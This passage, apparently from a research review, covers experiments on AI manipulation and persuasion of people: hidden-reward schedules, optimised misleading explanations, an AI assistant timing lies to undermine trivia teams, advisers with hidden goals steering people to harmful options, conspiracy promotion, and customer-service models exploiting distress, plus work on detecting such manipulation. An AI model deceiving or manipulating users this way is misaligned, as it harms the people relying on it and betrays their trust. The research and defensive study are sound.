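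Other adaptive programs had the same opportunity to hide rewards and did worse. A likely reason is that they relied on wrong assumptions about how people would respond. In simulations, such errors removed nearly all of an adaptive schedule's effect. The organizers released data from random schedules, so it contained few examples of players reacting to a deliberate strategy. RaCaS was tested and adjusted on real players before it was entered.

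### Models or intuition

The organizers had set up the competition to compare two methods of steering choices. A choice architect, in Dan and Loewenstein's terms, works from qualitative principles, such as the idea that first impressions count most, while a choice engineer works from a quantitative model and can search for the best schedule by computer. The organizers argued that engineering should win if the models are accurate enough. They also thought a competition was a good way to compare the models themselves, since controlling behaviour in new conditions is a harder test than fitting old data.

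*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concludes that engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used the CATIE model and clearly beat those based on Q-learning or intuition.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same competition. RaCaS was built on a hunch that people like patterns, without a fitted model, and it beat everything else. They add that models based only on learning from rewards can't easily explain why RaCaS works.

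The results behind the two conclusions don't conflict, because the organizers' result concerns the fixed track and RaCaS won the adaptive one. But neither side's general claim is very secure. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who created RaCaS, also designed a fixed schedule by intuition, and its score of about 64% was not significantly different from that of the CATIE schedule, according to Springer Nature Communities. In the adaptive case, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, a neural network that learned everything from data and used no psychological principle, reached 70% in essentially the same game. RaCaS, a hand-written rule, did about as well. That may mean that about 70% is near the limit for this game, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose many of RaCaS's settings arbitrarily and expect that tuning would improve it.

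### What an average of 69.8% hides

Loewenstein said in the announcement of the organizers' results that models can influence behaviour "reliably and efficiently". The results justify this for the average of a group, but they don't seem to justify it for a single player.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues give the effect of RaCaS as d = 1.16, which here is the average shift away from 50% divided by the standard deviation between players. The standard deviation must then be

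(69.8 − 50) / 1.16 ≈ 17 percentage points.

If players' scores follow a bell curve, about 12% of them, or one in eight, picked the target less than half the time.

A bell curve can't be exactly right, because it implies that about 4% of players picked the target more than 100% of the time. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread stays between 0% and 100%, and puts 14% of players below one half. The published results are consistent with these estimates, as far as they can be compared. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues ranked all 262 players by how far they favoured the target, and describe the 207th as weakly biased, so at most the 55 players ranked lower, or 21%, could have leaned the other way. Under the bell curve, the 207th player would have picked the target about 56% of the time.

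How reliable RaCaS looks depends on what a manipulator needs. Both curves imply that 86% to 88% of players picked the target more often than not, although about half would have done so without any manipulation. Only about 11% or 12% picked it at least nine times in ten. A manipulator who needed a player to pick the target on one specific choice would have failed about 30% of the time.

Players probably differ in susceptibility, since choice noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only 4.6 points if every pick were independent and every player had the same 69.8% chance. But picks in this game are not independent, and the loop that steers most players can also amplify small accidents in either direction. A player who happens to find two rewards on the other side early on may keep going back there and find more, while an equally susceptible player who misses them may never return.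 Part of the 17-point spread may therefore be luck that built up over 100 picks.

The d of 1.16 also makes RaCaS look far stronger than an ordinary nudge, for which the original, disputed average was 0.43. Most of that difference comes from averaging 100 picks per player, which removes much of the noise and so shrinks the standard deviation that the effect is divided by to get d. On a single pick, a rise from 50% to 69.8% corresponds to a d of about 0.46.

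### Predicting who will yield

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Attractor Inversion* that a player's behaviour before an attack predicts how easy that player is to steer, which would be very useful for a manipulator to know. They studied adversarial rewards in a two-option game and a go/no-go task, using recurrent networks with only four units so that they could see how the networks worked. For each player, they calculated where the network's preference would settle if the same event, such as an unrewarded pick, kept happening.

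This resting point correlated with susceptibility at r = −0.60, so it accounted for about 36% of the variation between people. Coincidentally, George and colleagues also classed 36% of people as resistant. These people had been close to indifferent between the options at the start.

If susceptibility here means how far a person's preference moved, as its units suggest, the result is less useful to a manipulator than it sounds. People who start out strongly against the target have further to move, so a negative correlation would appear even if everyone's final preference were random. In that case, each extra logit of initial preference for the target would reduce the movement by 1 logit on average. George and colleagues found a reduction of 0.86, so two people who began 1 logit apart would end up only about 0.14 logits apart on average. A manipulator who knows someone's initial preference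 can therefore predict a good deal about how far they will move, but hardly anything about their final choice, which is what the manipulator cares about.

George and colleagues want to use such models to protect users. A company or regulator could fit a small network to each user's records and look for preferences that have drifted outside the normal range.

### Optimized explanations and timed lies

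Adaptive rewards require control over what people earn. A more ordinary way to influence people is to give them advice from an AI system while they make the decision themselves. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, changed only the explanation that came with the advice.

In one task, people read a short profile of someone and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system gave its own answer and a score for each of seven features, such as age and occupation, showing how much the feature had supported that answer. Li and Yin first collected people's decisions with ordinary explanations and trained a small network H to predict them. Then they ran a gradient attack on the explanation:

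eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − η∇[ L(H(x, y, eₜ), target) + λ · C(eₜ, y) ]

x is the profile, y is the AI system's answer, e is the list of scores and η is the step size. L falls as the network gives the target decision more probability. C penalizes explanations whose scores, added up, no longer support the AI system's answer.

This procedure is almost the same as the standard attack on a classifier, except that a model of people replaces the classifier. Li and Yin aimed to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, they wanted people to answer "more than $50,000" whenever the profile was of a man and "less" whenever it was of a woman. Other tasks involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and spotting political bias or toxic language in text.

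Between 65 and 92 new people in each task saw the manipulated explanations. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing how often people made each of two kinds of mistake about the two groups. In three of the four tasks, one of these two measures was significantly worse than with ordinary explanations, and in the toxicity task the change was borderline significant. People rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to guide people towards better decisions, accuracy rose significantly in three tasks.

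Li and Yin's study is a real but modest demonstration that gradients from a model of people can steer people. The networks predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, after training on data from 42 to 80 people per task. Li and Yin fitted one network to each task rather than to each person, and they did not adapt explanations to a person's earlier reactions. The attack also had only seven scores to change. With so few, knowing which way to change each score makes a push only about 2.6 times as strong as guessing, compared with 388 times for a photograph.

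*When AI Persuades* (2026) treats such attacks as a separate class and proposes a measure similar to an attack success rate. The measure is how often people keep trusting a wrong answer when its explanation is written to mislead them.

In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues did adapt the advice to the people receiving it. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, they divided points between their own answers and the assistant's, and the team scored the points it had put on correct answers. The assistant was honest for ten rounds and right 75% of the time. In each of the other fifteen, it chose whether to lie. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the team's best player so far.

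Each lie costs the assistant some trust, so it has to decide when lying is worth the price. One version used a psychological model in which trust follows a Beta distribution:

trust ~ Beta(1 + w₁ × correct answers, 1 + w₂ × wrong answers)

If both weights are 1, average trust in an assistant with eight correct answers and two wrong ones is 9/12, or 75%. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or 69%. The second version replaced this formula with a neural network trained on earlier teams and planned five rounds ahead.

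Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's later rounds with its first ten, when the assistant was honest. Scores fell significantly for the 13 teams that met the neural-network version, but not for the 12 that met the psychological-model version (p = 0.12). The 2026 version of *Learning to Lie* describes the psychological model as not far behind. Teams also put fewer points on the assistant's answers as the game went on, though Musaffar and colleagues say the distrust came too late to prevent the damage. No team had an assistant that lied as often but at random moments, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from good timing and how much from getting more wrong answers.

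### Two squares and a few cents

The reward experiments give the clearest evidence that closed-loop optimization works on people's choices, but their conditions favoured the manipulator in nearly every way. Players began with no reason to prefer either square. For someone with a 5% chance of choosing an option, the same shift of 0.84 logits would raise that chance only to about 11%.

Being steered cost people very little money. Under RaCaS, those who divided their picks fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, a difference worth 3.4 cents. With more money at stake, players might explore more and discover the hidden rewards, or they might stick more closely to a pattern that seemed to earn rewards. We can't tell which from the competition. Li and Yin's tasks were closer to real decisions, but people still earned only $1.20 for taking part and at most another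 dollar for accuracy.

The games also offered a hundred chances to influence the same person within minutes, each with an immediate and unambiguous response. Few decisions outside a laboratory are like that, although apps and online games that control when users receive rewards come fairly close. People choose a pension only once or twice in a lifetime, so a closed-loop system would have almost no responses to learn from.

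Finally, players could learn about the squares only by picking them. Dan and Loewenstein mention a variant in which players also see what the other option would have paid. A program couldn't hide any rewards in that version, so the loop that drove much of RaCaS's success would break. Outside the laboratory, people can often learn about an option without choosing it, by reading a review or asking a friend, unless the manipulator controls those sources too.

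## Conversation experiments: tailoring and live adaptation by AI

A chatbot that argues with someone can read their objections and answer them, though it can't hide rewards from them or watch them make a hundred choices in a few minutes. The conversation is closed-loop because each of the chatbot's replies depends on what the person has just written. But the chatbot gets only one run, typically six or seven exchanges long. It can't return the person to their starting opinion and try a different opening, and it has no gradient for finding which words would have changed their opinion more.

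Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the experiments below were designed to test persuasion, but the AI systems in them often made false claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI model and others to a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

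| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned more when they persuaded more. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

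In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

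### Speed and length

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' speed and length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

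The slowed AI still answered objections, and its conversations had as many exchanges as before. But it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average shift very well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies, and much less from any insight into the person. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the restriction changed speed and length together and nobody varied the number of claims on its own.

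The human persuaders' results also suggest that a talent for reading people made little difference. Their effects varied little from person to person, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points across the classes, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Conversations that relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts.

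Adding more claims brings diminishing returns. If the number of claims explains the whole 4.2-point difference between the slowed and the unrestricted AI, each doubling of that number adds about 2.6 points. Gaining another 10 points would then take more than 500 claims in one conversation. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it illustrates the difference from an attack on a classifier, where the effects of thousands of tiny changes in the right direction simply add up.

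Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. If the last explanation is right, the AI is trying dozens of arguments at once and doesn't have to predict which will work. Information about the person would then add little, because the AI already covers most of the arguments.

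### Tailoring to personal data

A persuader can tailor a message before the conversation begins, using facts such as the person's age, party or personality. Political campaigners call this microtargeting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than unmatched ones, across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. However, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you*, the outcomes included people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, and a message that people rate highly may not change their minds.

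Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured changes in opinion instead. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about each reader. The tailored messages raised support by 4.83 points on average, the best generic message by 6.20, and messages tailored to the wrong facts by 3.12. The difference between tailored and generic messages wasn't significant overall, but the tailored ones did significantly worse on two of the issues. Using more facts about the reader didn't make the messages more persuasive.

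*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a persuader who can tailor messages can still send the generic one. A perfectly informed persuader could therefore never lose by tailoring. Tailoring could do worse than no tailoring here because GPT-4 evidently couldn't predict which message suited which reader, and it may have been writing for stereotypes. The result tells us little about what a better-informed persuader could do, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that it doesn't rule out effective tailoring by AI.

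Debates between people and GPT-4 seemed to give stronger evidence for tailoring. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them. When GPT-4 did not have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with that same human opponent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

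The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but this was due to a calculation error that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in *Author Correction*. The facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (on the logit scale, an estimate of 0.40 and an interval from about −0.03 to 0.82). The data are compatible both with no benefit and with an effect about as large as that of RaCaS, the best adaptive program in the reward competition.

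In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, testing 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Of their three methods of tailoring, one gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and the other two also used personal data in training. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounts for very little of the effect.

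These studies mostly tailored their arguments to facts about people, such as age and party, which may be poor predictors of how someone responds to an argument. None of them used a record of how the person had responded to earlier persuasion attempts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at choosing arguments to suit a person.

### Answering objections

An experimenter can measure what live replies add by comparing a conversation with a fixed message written by the same model. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. With both models, a fixed message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10.

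Answering objections doesn't account for all of this difference, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more text than the fixed messages. A fairer test would give readers a fixed text with as many claims as the conversation.

The slowed AI in the 2026 experiments wrote only about 350 words per conversation but still moved people by nearly 10 points, so the exchange itself may help. That comparison is rough because the models, issues and participants were different.

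Other researchers found no clear benefit from conversation. In Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also reports that fixed messages were as effective as conversations. But a difference of 3 points is easy to miss, since an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 700 people per group if opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. The much larger 2025 experiments are therefore better evidence, at least that a conversation persuades more than a short message.

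### Training on measured persuasion

A developer can also train a model to persuade people using records of what has worked. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in two ways in their 2025 experiments. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which was not significant.

The second method was closer to an attack on a classifier. It used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would persuade the person. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model served as a surrogate for people in general, and the persuader tested its replies on that surrogate before the person saw any of them.

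This search added 2.32 points with openly available models. It raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The search added only 0.63 points with commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. One likely reason is that these models drafted very similar replies, which left the search little to choose from. The search also had to keep the persuasion strategy the model started with, so a search that could change strategy would probably add more.

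| Kind of adaptation | Compared with | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to personal data | The same AI without the data | 0.43 points |
| Live conversation | A 200-word message from the same model | 2.94 to 3.60 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | The same AI without the search | 2.32 points (open models), 0.63 points (commercial models) |

The gains may not be additive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, tailoring and training they had tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Those effects are large for political opinions, but they are group averages.

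Researchers can run far more trials if they replace people with simulations. *ToMAP* (2025) trained a persuader by rewarding it for shifting the attitude of a simulated partner. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with frozen weights as the simulated person, and estimated its beliefs at each turn from the scores it computed for possible answers. This feedback, which a real person can't provide, lets the persuader learn which turn had an effect even if the simulated person's reply doesn't reveal it.

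How well such training works depends on how closely the simulation resembles real people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how human the responses of real and simulated people looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80 on average, an ordinary language model playing a person scored about 65, and a simulation that explicitly tracked related beliefs scored 81.

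The choice of simulation also changed which persuaders looked best. The ordinary simulated person moved about 8 points towards a naive persuader, while the one with explicit beliefs moved about 7 points away. A persuader trained on the ordinary simulation could easily learn tricks that fail on people. In the reward games, an adversary trained on the wrong kind of simulated player lost most of its effect.

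### Large shifts and no shift

Some of these experiments also show how individual responses varied around the average. In the 2026 comparison with experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different types of human persuader. This is the closest these experiments come to an attack success rate, and about half of the initial opponents still did not support the proposal. Some of the 48% may have started near the middle and crossed over by chance.

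Moore and colleagues asked people to rate their opinions again after each of GPT-5's messages, then sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings had changed. One group of 44 moved by an average of only 4 points, while the other 40 moved by 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. People therefore responded very differently, which can't be seen from the overall average, and later messages did not keep adding to the effect of earlier ones. This doesn't prove that there are two distinct types of people, because the sorting method will divide almost any data into groups.

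Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared the spread of responses to two opposite messages. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted the theories and lowered it by 12.1 points when it debunked them. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

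Debunking and promotion moved people by similar amounts on average, but large changes were more common with debunking. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But part of the difference could come from the scale. People started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall (55 points) than to rise (45), and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40.

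People also differed in ways that a persuader could partly predict. Costello and colleagues used machine learning to sort participants by how far the AI was likely to move them. The gap in belief between promotion and debunking was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, and frequent users of AI were harder to move. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. Someone looking for easy targets would therefore do better to ask about trust in AI than about party, although even the figure for the most movable quarter is an average across a group.

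Few of these studies report how many people moved away from the persuader's position. Salvi and colleagues found that opinions hardened on average in every type of debate except those against GPT-4 with personal data. But participants had to argue for an assigned side, so they may have persuaded themselves. Counting the people whose ratings moved away from the persuader's position wouldn't show how many the persuader had pushed away, because some ratings would move that way through choice noise alone.

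### What changed the effect of conspiracy arguments

Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as a version without safeguards, raising belief by 11.9 points. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

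In the last experiment, three newer models from Anthropic, Google and xAI raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

The effect was also easy to reverse, at least immediately. After the first experiment, another AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level.

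### Advisers with hidden goals

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of AI advice that secretly favours one answer, rather than arguing for it openly. Each of the 233 participants read about a hypothetical user's problem and rated four possible solutions. One was best, and the other three were harmful in different ways. For someone choosing a fitness tracker, for example, the harmful options included a product that might not exist and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

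Participants then discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had an adviser with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a friend, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-goal adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one. The hidden goal therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful switch by about five in these scenarios, and by three or four in the financial ones. The financial figure is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives switch rates of 62.3% and 35.8%, while its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%.

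The psychological tactics didn't increase the rate of harmful switches, which was 59.6% in the financial scenarios and 41.5% in the emotional ones. Perhaps GPT-4o could already use the tactics without being given them, or perhaps a trusted adviser doesn't need them. All three advisers also received the participant's personality traits, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring helped.

The odds ratios are high for this literature, but the conditions favoured the adviser. Participants chose between unbranded products for an imaginary user and had nothing to lose. Part of the contrast also came from good advice in the neutral group, where people switched to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the hidden-goal group. Even then, the hidden-goal adviser produced no harmful switch in nearly four out of ten financial cases and more than half of the emotional ones.

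### Repeated conversations with one person

None of these experiments optimized a persuader over many rounds against the same person, though some studies do follow people for longer. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which people had four persuasive conversations with an AI, one a week and ten turns each, with the same procedure every week. Such data could help someone model how an individual responds over time, but the study didn't test a persuader that learns from each session how to do better in the next.

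Akbulut and colleagues tested an AI with memory. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received their answers to a long survey, and a third received no information about them. People's views of the chatbot changed over the week, mainly because they kept using it and much less because of personalization. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. But the chatbot gave advice and had not been trained to move people towards a chosen opinion.

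In these experiments, the persuasive effect of a conversation faded, though repetition might make it last longer. In the 2026 expert comparison, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

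Suppose that an AI talks to someone once a month, that each conversation adds 13 points, and that 40% of the total carries over to the next month. The effect right after a conversation then levels off at

13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points.

Under these assumptions, repeated conversations would increase the AI's influence but wouldn't give it complete control. Nobody has tested the assumption that a tenth conversation adds as much as the first. It may add less because the person has already heard the best arguments, or more because the AI has learned which arguments work on them.

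Learning which arguments work on one person would be slow. Suppose a persuader compares two strategies on a person whose shift in opinion varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 15 points. If one strategy is 3 points better, confirming this by the usual statistical standard would take nearly 800 conversations, or about 180 hours at 14 minutes each. If it is 10 points better, confirming it would take about 70 conversations, or 16 hours. The persuader would also need a fresh topic each time, because it can't reset the person's opinion on an old one, and a strategy that works on housing policy may fail on vaccines.

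Some people use chatbots for that many hours, so a company that records users' conversations and can measure changes in their opinions could detect the larger difference. We don't know whether strategies differ by 10 points for the same person. The 0.43-point gain from tailoring is a poor guide to this, because the persuaders knew only a few facts about each person and had never seen that person respond to an argument. The experiments also don't show whether the people whose opinions didn't change would have resisted any argument, or only the ones they heard in a single conversation.

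## Whether people notice manipulation and change in response

In the standard attack on a classifier, nothing checks the input for tampering, and the classifier doesn't change after an error. People can notice that someone is manipulating them, and a failed attempt may make them warier of the next one. Optimizing against one person takes many attempts, so even a modest tendency to notice or become warier could matter a great deal.

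### Shoppers and a biased assistant

Measuring how well people detect manipulation requires both the hit rate, which is the share of manipulated people who report manipulation, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of people who report it when nobody has manipulated them. The hit rate means little alone, because people who always reported manipulation would have a perfect one.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Some people used a search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others talked to an AI shopping assistant, which either only listed the sponsored books first or also tried to persuade people to choose them. Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias.

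| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | about 12% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The two approximate figures follow from other averages in the paper. The search page barely influenced anyone, since 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so its 12% is a rough false-alarm rate. A hit rate of 22.3% is poor by comparison, and 14.6% is barely above the false-alarm rate. But most people who reported bias in the persuasive assistant had noticed something real, because 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

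The assistant was less persuasive when it also had to conceal what it was doing. Its effect relative to the search page fell from about 1.7 logits to about 0.9. Adversarial patches similarly weaken when an attacker adjusts them to escape a detector.

### Good reviews for bad advisers

Most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment rated the advisers that were secretly steering them towards a harmful option as helpful. The share was 76% to 87%, depending on the adviser and the kind of problem, compared with 87% to 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

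Some people brought up ulterior motives without being asked. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% did so after talking to the adviser with only a hidden goal, 28.9% after talking to the one that also had a list of psychological tactics, and none after talking to the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, in the same order. These rates are rough because each group had only about 40 people, but the tactics seem to have made the financial adviser's manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

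In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people also thought well of the AI that promoted conspiracy theories. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that debunked the theories, and considered the two about equally unbiased. Yet an automatic fact-check found that 26.5% of the promoter's claims were false, and 11.8% of the debunker's. The promoter may have had an easier task, because the debunker had to contradict something the person half believed.

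Ratings are an indirect test of detection. Li and Yin's participants generally rated manipulated explanations about as highly as genuine ones for satisfaction and ease of understanding, but each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two. In the toxicity task, however, people who saw manipulated explanations trusted the AI system less than did one of the two groups given standard explanations.

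People spot manipulation much more easily when they can compare it with a neutral reply, which someone using a chatbot at home never sees. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people each looked at 11 pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They recognized the manipulation in 82.9% of the pairs. The rate was 91% when the manipulative reply favoured a brand, but 50% when it relied on excessive flattery.

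### Noticing and resisting

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors a conversation with an AI and warns the user about manipulative replies. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that tried to steer them at set points. They could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

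Without the program, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, although the people who got them didn't flag significantly more replies. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either figure. Briefing people before the conversation didn't significantly help, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

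So people can resist manipulation without reporting that they noticed it, and they can also notice it and go along anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another shopping experiment in which people who correctly identified an assistant's steering still often chose the product it promoted.

The content of a warning also matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

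A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its purpose. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points, but about half of the effect remained.

A warning had less effect on the book buyers. Salvi and colleagues told another group that the assistant would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". Still, 55.5% chose one, which was not significantly below the 61.2% without the warning. One reason may be that the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the others, so readers had little to gain by resisting. After the experiment, people learned which books had been sponsored and could swap theirs for a dollar. In the groups with a persuasive assistant, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage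 points, from between 30% and 39%.

Another approach, which psychologists call inoculation, is to teach people about manipulation techniques in advance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognize the technique, but it helped them judge what was true only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

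Most of this evidence concerns static messages rather than conversations. Warnings also become less effective as people get used to them, though changing their appearance slows this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their disclosure, which people saw in a single conversation, might weaken in the same way.

### Detecting exploitation by computer

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service assistants that had been given a secret goal by the company that runs them. In one case, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a secret goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the company told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

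The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models, 12 of which used a customer's distress or money worries to push the company's goal. They trained detectors to distinguish this exploitation from ordinary salesmanship. On test sets with equal numbers of each, the best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message. Language models without special training averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

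The detector missed 14% to 30% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, depending on the type. It missed only 3% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite, for example that money was no issue. Sympathetic replies to distressed customers also mention the distress, which may be why they are hard to tell from exploitative ones.

Detection also got worse when the vulnerability had not appeared in the training data. Jiang and colleagues report that AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random exploitative reply higher than a random ordinary sales pitch, fell from 84% to 73%.

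When the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal, exploitation remained as easy to detect as before. Telling whether the company was behind a sales pitch became close to guesswork, with an AUROC of 53% for commercial models and 61% for openly available ones. Two human annotators did little better, getting 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 right. Training the detector on several styles of instruction, including hidden ones, raised the AUROC for commercial models from 53% to 84%.

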